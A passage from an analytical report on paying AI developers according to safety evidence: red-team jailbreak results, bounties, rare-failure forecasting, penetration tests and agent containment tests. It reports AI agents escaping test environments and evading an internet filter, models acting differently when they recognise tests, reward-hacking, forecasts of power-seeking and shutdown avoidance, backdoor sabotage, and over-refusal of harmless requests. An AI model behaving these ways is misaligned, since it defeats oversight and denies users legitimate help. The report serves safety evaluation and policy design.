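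The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that by May 2026 Davies's team had obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. This result can't be added to the series that runs from 10 minutes to seven hours, because it concerns a different kind of request. The testers' tools have also changed. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation lets experts break a safeguard in less time, so an unchanged safeguard looks weaker than it did a year earlier. A payer that wants to compare years would have to test an old model alongside the new one and base payment on the ratio of the two results.

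Luck also affects how long a single search takes. Suppose the experts have the same chance of success in every hour. A safeguard that takes ten hours to break on average will fall within the first hour about 10% of the time and last more than thirty hours 5% of the time. The times to break two equally strong safeguards would differ by a factor of forty or more in about one comparison in twenty. AISI's result is therefore decent evidence that the later model was harder to break, but the true ratio could be far from forty. Averaging the times of sixteen independent teams would reduce the standard error to a quarter of the average, at sixteen times the cost.

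Red-team findings are also only indirectly linked to catastrophe. AISI warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests does not show whether its answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. Attackers can also switch models, so raising the time needed to break one model's safeguards from seven hours to 70 achieves little if an equally capable rival can be broken in 10 minutes. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used models still give society time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widespread.

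### Bounties

A bounty offers outsiders a prize for a working attack. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a new set of filters. About 340 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, four of them passed all eight levels, and the company paid $55,000. That is about $15 an hour, so many participants were probably not motivated by the money, and commissioning an attack would cost more than these payouts suggest.

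A bounty may go unclaimed because the safeguard is strong or because nobody thought the prize was worth the effort. Someone who expects a 10% chance of success after 100 hours of work will ignore a $25,000 prize if their time is worth more than $25 an hour. A developer that sets its own prizes can therefore keep its bounties unclaimed by offering too little.

Someone must also decide what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. If a payment had depended on whether it was, Anthropic would have been ruling on a claim in which it had a stake.

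Anthropic later published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking, and invited researchers to submit such jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. The scale rates each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could discover it. The total score determines which of five levels the jailbreak falls into, each meant to be several times more serious than the last. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it.

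Weighting findings by severity is better than counting them, for the same reason as with near misses. But the severity scale measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond the tools already available at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that leads a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects it. Likewise, a jailbreak scores lower once a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. This scoring makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but if payments depended on it, a developer would benefit from a competitor's weak safeguards.

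### What 10,000 failed attempts show

Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, which would mean 300,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. To show with the same confidence that there is at most one failure a day, the team would need about three billion attempts without a success.

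The calculation holds only if the attempts resemble real use, and a red team's attempts usually don't. They are far more hostile than the average query, so 300,000 is probably much too high for ordinary users. They may also be less inventive than those of a determined attacker with months to work, so the bound may be too low for that attacker. And 10,000 variations on fifty ideas can be closer to fifty independent trials than to 10,000. With only fifty trials, the bound would rise to 6%.

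### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A language model's answers vary, so it may refuse a question 99 times and answer it on the hundredth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, presents a way to learn from failed attempts. It estimates each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour, and studies how the largest values grow with the number of queries.

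Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. They fitted the constants to the ten most dangerous test queries and extended the line.

For example, suppose the top one in 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing harmful instructions and the top one in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula implies that every further tenfold increase will also shrink it by a third.

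| Queries | Chance of harm from the most dangerous query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been much larger. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries.

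Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere, using 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from zero to one. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six. A payer should worry most about the ten queries that determine the forecast, because a developer that knew them could train the model to refuse those ten, which would lower the forecast far more than the actual risk.

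Two later methods need fewer samples. One, from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), alters the target model's internals to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then corrects for how much less likely the original was to give them. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is one in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of that size from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 to find ten failures. But testers need access to the model's internals, and each estimate covers only one query.

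In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of rare, extreme answers using only a model's outputs. Their program generates random prompts by a fixed recipe, keeps those that produced the worst answers, searches for similar prompts that produce worse ones, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth in each of three rounds, and a fifth of the final group exceeds the chosen threshold, the estimated rate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or two in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. They tested it on answers that were far too long or repetitive, rather than dangerous ones, and found that the estimates varied substantially with the recipe. They present the results as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

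The best evidence on rates of misbehaviour in real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and used another model to classify the misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use.

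Where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a kind of cheating called calculator hacking, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies against a forecast of 1.7. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall, since many rates hardly changed.

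A payer could use this method to check a developer's forecast against what happened, which few safety indicators allow. But the smallest rate of new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues set out to detect was about 0.003%, which would still be 30,000 replies a day for a model answering a billion queries daily. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the conversations are private. Forecasts based on a public collection of chats were weaker but still informative.

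### The ZEW milestone scheme

*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) proposes that the European Union pay for safety according to red-team results. The EU would announce a series of safety milestones, each harder than the last and with a larger reward. The first developer whose model reached a milestone would receive its reward, and the others could compete for the next one. Firms, universities and other institutions could take part, and a board of experts would advise on the milestones, measures and rewards.

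Rehse and colleagues hope that the milestones will make progress on safety as predictable as progress on capabilities. Developers could raise billions for larger models because they could show investors that performance improved steadily with size. Similar payments have worked before. Donors guaranteed a price for a pneumococcal vaccine before it existed, which gave companies a reason to develop it.

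A model would have to do well on both safety and usefulness, because if only safety were measured, a model that never answers would score best. For safety, red teams would try to make the model misbehave in a chosen way, such as stating falsehoods or producing harmful content, and validators would check the results. For usefulness, the EU could use something like Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare the answers of two unnamed models.

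The EU would set the rewards by asking developers how much they need, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. To discourage this, Rehse and colleagues propose that the EU also ask each surveyed developer how much it would pay for something else, such as advanced chips. Each would then have to buy the chips at a price given by another developer that had named a similar reward. The idea is that developers with expensive plans need large rewards and also value chips highly, so a developer that overstates its needs will overpay for chips.

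Suppose a developer needs €50 million and values a chip at €30,000, while developers that need €200 million value one at €40,000. If it claims to need €200 million and has to buy 1,000 chips at €40,000 each, it overpays by €10 million. But if the claim raises the reward to €200 million and the developer wins, it gains €150 million. Exaggerating is therefore profitable if the chance of both raising the reward and winning it is above about 7%. With only a few serious contenders, that chance could easily be higher, so the obligation to buy would have to be much larger to deter exaggeration. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers might misunderstand the procedure or collude to push up the rewards, and think that careful design could limit this.

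Paying only the first to reach a milestone keeps the EU's costs predictable. But attackers can choose the weakest model, so the public may gain most when the last of the leading developers reaches it, and the scheme pays nothing for that. The EU could require winners to publish their models, an option Rehse and colleagues mention. This would spread the safety techniques, but nobody could repair the published models if someone broke their safeguards.

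### Would collective red-teaming resist gaming?

Because challengers and validators would use different approaches, Rehse and colleagues expect their collective judgment to be "relatively robust and unlikely to be gameable". A simple calculation supports this if the testers really do differ. Ten teams that each have an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw will all miss it about 3% of the time, compared with 70% if they use the same tools and all succeed or fail together.

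A varied group of testers doesn't help if the developer decides who they are or what they look for. By Davies's figures, AISI's experts could report five hours if the test covers biology or 10 minutes if it covers other harmful content, so a developer with a say would choose biology. The payer should pick the testers and pay them the same whatever they find. It could also draw the topics at random after the developer has submitted its model.

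Developers can also repair the failures that testers have found and leave the rest. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models with automated attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed attacks almost never worked, and attacks that adapted to the model's responses caused most of the remaining failures. A payer that reused a published list of attacks would therefore see excellent results from a model that a persistent attacker could still break.

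The remedy is to keep some tests undisclosed, but this is hard. AISI passes its findings to developers so that they can fix the flaws, which makes the models safer but means the test can't be reused to score them. The payer can score a model before disclosing the findings, then use new attacks in the next round.

The payer can also estimate how many flaws remain by comparing the findings of two independent teams. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a quarter of all flaws, which suggests a total of about 60. The two lists contain 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain unknown. Easy flaws tend to appear on both lists, so the true number is probably higher. The developer cannot improve this estimate just by fixing the listed flaws, since new teams would look for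 new ones.

Refusing harmless requests is a less clear case of gaming, because it can make a model safer. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and calls this a safety margin. In September 2026 it reported that the newer Claude Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless requests, although fewer than Fable 5 had at launch, and that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Blocking harmless requests makes a model less useful to users. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. A payer that ignored these refusals would encourage developers to keep widening the margin, so it should also test the model on harmless requests that look suspicious and pay less if the model refuses too many.

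Rehse and colleagues thought Chatbot Arena would be hard to game as a measure of usefulness. Four months later, in April 2025, Meta took second place with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked about thirtieth. Researchers then reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch. Even if 27 versions are equally good, the best score among them will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. Having thousands of independent voters did not prevent this, because Meta chose which of its versions they saw. A safety payer would have the same problem unless it tested the model that the public uses and retested it without notice after release.

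A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues found that models showed awareness of being tested far more often in conventional evaluations than in replayed conversations, where they showed it about as often as in real use. Red-teamers can make their attacks look more like ordinary use, but this may weaken them.

Small test budgets and repeated submissions make it easier for a flawed model to pass. If a milestone requires 100 attacks without a success, a model that fails on 2% of attacks has about a 13% chance of passing on one submission and a 76% chance of passing at least once in ten. With 300 attacks, its chance over ten submissions falls to about 2%. A model that fails on one attack in 1,000 would still pass the longer test 74% of the time on its first try. The payer should therefore fix the number of attacks and the hours of expert time in advance,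 use the same budget for every developer, and limit resubmissions.

The red-teaming budget should also grow with the payment. FAR.AI's search stopped at about $14,200 for the models it could not break, which is reasonable for a public ranking. If €50 million depended on the result, a developer could afford to spend thousands of times as much on passing that search, and a payer that spent so little on testing would have no way to notice that the developer had done so.

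## Security test results

In a security test, a skilled team attacks the developer itself. The team may break into the company's computers, deceive its staff, or try to get out of the closed environment where the company tests its AI agents. Red teams, by contrast, mostly attack a model through conversation, as any user could.

### How poor security could lead to a catastrophe

The best-studied danger is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without its filters or any monitoring. The research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. RAND also counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly. A payer should not reward a developer for guarding its own copies of weights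 it has published, because anyone can already get them.

A thief may also want the developer's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so stolen methods could save a rival years of work. Methods are harder to protect than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. But the thief would still have to build a dangerous model, so stealing methods is a longer route to a catastrophe than stealing weights.

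An insider could sabotage a model, for example by training it to misbehave when it receives a secret signal, or could switch off the programs that monitor it. RAND's study covers only theft, so a developer that follows its advice may still be vulnerable to sabotage, although limiting who can access the weights helps against both.

An AI agent is already inside the developer's defences, and the developer has to keep it there. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a test environment. A test of how well OpenAI keeps intruders out would probably not have shown how its own agents could leave that environment.

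### What a test measures

The testers usually have an agreed target, such as a marked file stored beside the weights. They report whether they reached it, how far they got if they did not, and how long the defenders took to notice them. The payer can later send the testers back to learn how long the company took to fix the vulnerabilities.

How long defenders take to notice the test team may matter as much as whether the team got in, because large models take a while to copy. If copying the weights takes t days, and defenders notice an intruder after D days on average, with the same chance of noticing in each hour the intruder remains undetected, the chance that a thief finishes unnoticed is e^(−t/D).

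| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy the weights | Average time to notice | Chance that the thief finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 1.85 days | 5 days | 69% |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.85 days | 1 day | 16% |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 5 days | 2.5% |

A payer that recorded only whether the testers got in would treat these three developers alike. The real chances are probably higher than those in the table, because a careful thief avoids whatever sets off the alarms.

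A successful break-in proves that a route exists, but a failed attempt shows only that this team did not find one in the time it had. If teams like this one succeed with probability p, a single failure rules out only values of p above 95%, at 95% confidence. Five failures by independent teams rule out values above 45%. Both figures apply only to teams of the same skill attacking the same systems, and a developer's systems and staff change constantly. Real attackers can also take years, and they can bribe or threaten employees, which hired testers are not allowed to do.

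### Simulated attacks on banks

British financial regulators have used a security testing programme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. Specialists identify which attackers could plausibly do severe harm to a firm, and testers then imitate those attackers on the firm's live systems.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 of these assessments. The testers mostly imitated hostile states, organised criminals and malicious insiders, and the most common scenarios involved compromised suppliers, deceived staff and insiders. They recorded 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Some firms kept passwords in spreadsheets, had helpdesks that barely checked who was calling, or missed the early stages of the attack. The same firms had rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. Threat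 intelligence is only one part of security, but the contrast is a reason not to base payments on self-assessments.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, requires the most important financial companies to undergo a similar test at least every three years. TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, sets out how to run the tests. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and only a small group inside the company knows about it. A company that uses its own testers must bring in outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders. Afterwards the authority attests that the test met the requirements, but not that the company is secure.

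Neither programme gives firms a pass mark. The Bank of England publishes only combined findings, and according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023), earlier results went only to the firms that took part. So outsiders cannot check whether the firms that did best in the tests later suffered fewer breaches. The British government reports that holders of its basic security certificate, Cyber Essentials, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims, but firms that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with.

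Both programmes are meant to help firms find and repair weaknesses, so a firm gains something when the testers get in. A payer that attached a large sum to the same tests should expect less cooperation from firms.

### Mock attacks at Y-12

The best-documented case of a gamed security test comes from Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that makes parts for American nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. A live mock attack there cost $50,000 to $85,000, so the plant simulated attacks on a computer and staged only some of them. On 26 June 2003, the guards won all four mock attacks staged that day, although the simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The site's manager became suspicious and asked the Inspector General of the US Department of Energy (DOE) to investigate.

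The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two of the guards tested had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. The inspectors judged the result unreliable. Several of the more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors they interviewed described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s. The inspectors found no documents to support or refute these accounts, and two employees whom witnesses had named denied them.

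Associated Press' *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reported that an executive of the guard company, Wackenhut, said the two were supervisors standing in for absent colleagues, who had reviewed the same material two weeks earlier with other supervisors. If so, even more of the defenders knew in advance what the drill would involve.

Wackenhut's pay depended on the government's opinion of its work, but the Inspector General reported no direct link between the fee and the results of mock attacks. The contract called for the required level of protection, and a separate plan set the criteria for an award fee. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Contracts at the Oak Ridge Reservation* (2006), the original hourly rates were meant to contain no profit, so the company was supposed to earn its profit through the fee. The maximum fee in 2005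 was $8.9 million. Associated Press reported that Wackenhut received $2.2 million and an "outstanding" rating for the period through July 2003, which included the compromised test.

The guards therefore had a reason to cheat even without a formula that paid them for winning. A consultant who had worked on security at the department's plants told the Associated Press that such cheating was common because a loss counted against the guards.

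Desmond (2007), in *Statement of William J. Desmond*, presented the government's defence to Congress. Desmond was chief of security at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for Y-12, and had recently chosen Wackenhut for a new contract. He said that the leak "had minimal impact" because the exercise was for training, not for checking the plant's protection, and that the problem had not recurred. The Inspector General, however, had said that the exercise was meant to gather realistic data for the site's security plan.

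In July 2012 three anti-nuclear activists cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that held the uranium. The Department of Energy (DOE) sent inspectors, who planned to give the guards a written test. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy in a guard's patrol vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that the inspectors had sent the test to the plant's operator to check its accuracy, because federal officials at the site often lacked the expertise. The operator passed it to the guard company, whose officers circulated the questions and answers as a training aid. The officers denied intending to cheat, which the Inspector General found hard to believe.

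Oak Ridge Today reported that the operator forfeited its entire security-related fee that year and a further $10 million. But the government took the money after a real intrusion, and earlier ratings had given little warning of it.

A later contract at another site did not pay guards for winning mock attacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Award Fee Plan* (2011) for Nevada instead rewarded the contractor for analysing the results and drawing lessons from them. For most other tests, the fee depended only on whether the contractor carried them out on schedule, though a few results did count, such as a pass rate of at least 80% for hand-held detectors of nuclear material. Under such a plan, a guard company has little reason to rig a mock attack, but also earns little more for being good at stopping one.

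### Security levels at AI developers

RAND's study is the usual reference for the security of AI developers. It identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker that the level should stop | Largest operation of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, $10,000 |
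| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, years, $1 billion |

A payer could commission a realistic test of level 3 for about $1 million. It could not buy one for level 5, because attackers at that level have state infrastructure and skills years ahead of anything public, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. For the top levels, a payer would have to rely on government agencies or on a review of the design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who apply five similar levels to a developer's methods, think the top two may be impossible without government help. Those two levels would involve shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel.

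The levels rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies, and averaged expert opinions to score how feasible each kind of theft was. Its benchmark for each level is a set of safeguards, so a developer could install everything on the list and still lose its weights to an employee who misuses them. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the weakest attackers could easily exploit careless staff and poor procedures to obtain a developer's methods.

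Anthropic put a stricter security standard, ASL-3, into effect with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders and by state programmes that specifically target the company, so full compliance would not amount to level 4. Documents like this mostly describe controls, but a payer needs to know what happened when somebody attacked those controls. The outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could supply such results if their terms allow them to attack the companies' defences and publish what they find.

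### Testing whether agents can get out

In a containment test, a human expert or a capable model starts where an agent would, with the same tools and permissions, and tries to reach the internet or another forbidden system. Testers can easily repeat this. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the chance of escape per attempt.

A model's attempts to escape are not independent if they all take place in one carefully prepared environment. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests that staff had configured wrongly, and a test in a correctly configured environment would not have revealed this. The payer should therefore pick environments at random from those in use. It should also repeat the test with each new model, because a barrier that contains one model may not contain one that is better at hacking.

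The payer could also test the alarms by staging harmless escapes at unannounced times. If the developer notices 16 out of 20, its detection rate is about 80%, with a plausible range of 56% to 94%. The staged escapes have to vary, or the developer could tune its alarms to recognise them.

So far, a payer has little to measure in OpenAI's response to its incidents. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, one of OpenAI's agents got past a filter on its internet access, and the company paused training of its top models. The pause removes the danger while it lasts, but a payer would need a test after training resumes to learn whether the new barriers work better than the old ones.

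### What cyber insurers do

Cyber insurers have struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. For years they relied on long annual questionnaires that customers filled in themselves, while the technology and the attackers kept changing. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew on this experience in 2025 when they argued that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI risks in a way that makes companies safer.

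Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers have begun to solve this problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on certain controls that a customer must have to get cover. These include multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack.

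Insurers can enforce these conditions after a breach. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel its policy with International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer hit by ransomware, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation. The threat of losing cover would matter little to an AI developer after a catastrophe, but it could deter false statements about security controls if smaller breaches were common enough to expose them.

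A required control can be present and still fail. CBEST's testers exploited helpdesks that did not check callers properly, a weakness that can undo the benefit of a strong login system. External scans would also miss a disloyal employee or an agent with too much access. A customer that has met the conditions earns nothing extra for exceeding them.

Trout notes that cyber insurance is profitable overall even though insurers price individual firms crudely, by size and sector. He sees a benefit in such pricing for AI, since a premium that rises with deployment still discourages reckless growth. He is making a case for charging on exposure, and he concedes Schwarcz and Wolff's point that the price may do little to reward precautions. Liability can even discourage repairs. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company,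 for fear of creating evidence of negligence.

### How a developer could pass without being secure

A developer that knows the date of a test can put extra staff on duty and postpone risky work. Witnesses told the Inspector General that managers at Oak Ridge swapped in their best guards for mock attacks and armed six or seven others who would not normally have been available. If a test may begin at any time in the year, and a developer can keep up such an effort for only two weeks, it has about a 4% chance of being ready when the test starts. Each scenario should also come as a surprise. At Y-12, word of the remaining targets spread among the guards after the first mock attack.

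Narrow scope is harder to spot because the test can be run honestly. A developer might let testers attack the servers that hold the weights but exclude its suppliers and staff, through whom testers usually got in during CBEST. The payer should name the targets, including the ability to alter a model as well as copy it, and let the testers choose how to reach them.

Testers may go easy on a developer that hires them and might hire them again. Wackenhut's staff helped plan the mock attacks that its guards had to repel, and the Inspector General called for firmer barriers between the two jobs. AI security has a similar shortage of independent experts. Dan Lahav, a co-author of RAND's study, runs Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for developers. As with red teams, the payer should choose and pay the testers, and some of its staff need to know enough to plan a test without the developer's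 help. A few people at the developer will still have to know about the test, to prevent accidents on live systems.

If nobody counts the attempts, a developer can also retest until it passes, as it could with red-team milestones. The payer should require the developer to register every test before it begins, and base payment on the average result. The payer can use follow-up tests to measure how quickly the developer fixed the vulnerabilities the testers found.

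## Capability assessments

A capability assessment measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, including on dangerous tasks such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards first to measure how much harm it could do without them.

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a risk, which also depends on how likely the harm is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, because the same biological knowledge can serve medical research or a weapon. A capability assessment therefore measures the hazard a developer has to manage, but not how well the developer manages it.

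Suppose one developer's model would have a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, but its safeguards prevent 95% of those catastrophes, leaving a yearly risk of 0.1%. A second developer has a weaker model with a 0.4% yearly risk and no safeguards. The second model is four times as dangerous, but a payer that rewarded low capability scores would pay its developer more. Such a payer would also reward a company for having a model two years out of date, whatever precautions the company took. Rewarding high scores would be worse, because the payer would be paying developers for dangerous capabilities.

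Low capability scores may deserve payment if the payer wants developers to slow down and build less capable models. The payer would have to match the income that a developer gives up, and a rival outside the scheme could still build the stronger model.

The other case is a model that is strong in general but that its developer has deliberately made weak at something dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions changes to training that limit a model's ability to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A payer could reward the gap between general and dangerous ability, if testers cannot easily restore the missing knowledge with further training.

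Feakins and colleagues object to judging AI systems only by tests at release. Aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout their development, and testing is one step among many. A developer whose model passes because it is too weak to do harm may have made no such decisions, and its next model may be capable of harm.

### How assessors measure capability

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of tasks, and the model may finish them much faster.

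METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind each figure. Assessors first need tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check, which METR draws mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so two hours and eight hours give four hours.

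The assessors then connect the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. They choose the scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They then run the model six times on each task that counts, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text. Programs and people check for cheating, and several reviewers decide the flagged cases. The assessment takes at least one to two weeks, and METR lacks the capacity to assess every important model.

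The last step is to fit a curve. In a simple version, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model completes half-hour tasks 80% of the time and 18-hour tasks 10% of the time. The second figure matters for safety, since an attacker who can try ten times may need only one success. But repeated attempts help less than the curve suggests. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on about another third, so trying again would have helped only with the rest.

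### Capability as a measure of exposure

Car insurers charge more for more miles and use a driver's record to judge how well they drive. A payer could use a model's capabilities as insurers use mileage, to scale a charge or decide which safeguards a developer must have, and use other evidence to judge how well the developer uses those safeguards. Nuclear premiums also depend on a measure of exposure, the reactor's size and location.

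Computing power, which Friedman would use to approximate risk, is easier to measure than capabilities. But if algorithms keep improving as fast as they did up to 2023, in two years the same computers will be able to train a model that once needed eight times as many. Measuring capabilities directly would capture that improvement.

OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity, as a basis for shared safety standards. It shows how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Models process text in pieces called tokens. If a model gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

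exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N).

A model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raises two objections to perplexity as a measure of intelligence in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the later stages that teach it to reason and use tools. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differ little although almost three years separate them, so a charge based on perplexity would have been nearly the same for both.

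The other objection is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log probability of −2,000. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,100, their perplexities are 4.7 and 6.2. A payer could correct for this by dividing the log probability by the number of letters instead of tokens, but would still depend on the developer to choose the test passages fairly.

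Mileage is also a good basis for charges because driving twenty thousand miles is roughly twice as dangerous as driving ten thousand. Nobody knows whether a model with a 20-hour horizon is twice as dangerous as one with a 10-hour horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the scale on a thermometer does. We can usually rank models by their scores, but we can't tell from the scores how much better one model is than another.

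In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that, in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A rise in the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. A charge of $1 million per doubling would come to $3.3 million for either rise, while a charge of $1 million per added hour would come to $450,000 for the first and $4.5 million for the second. Neither formula has any established relation to the chance of a catastrophe.

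The assessment also has to measure the kind of ability the payer is concerned about. METR (2026) notes that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks. A payer worried about biological weapons would need a separate assessment of biology.

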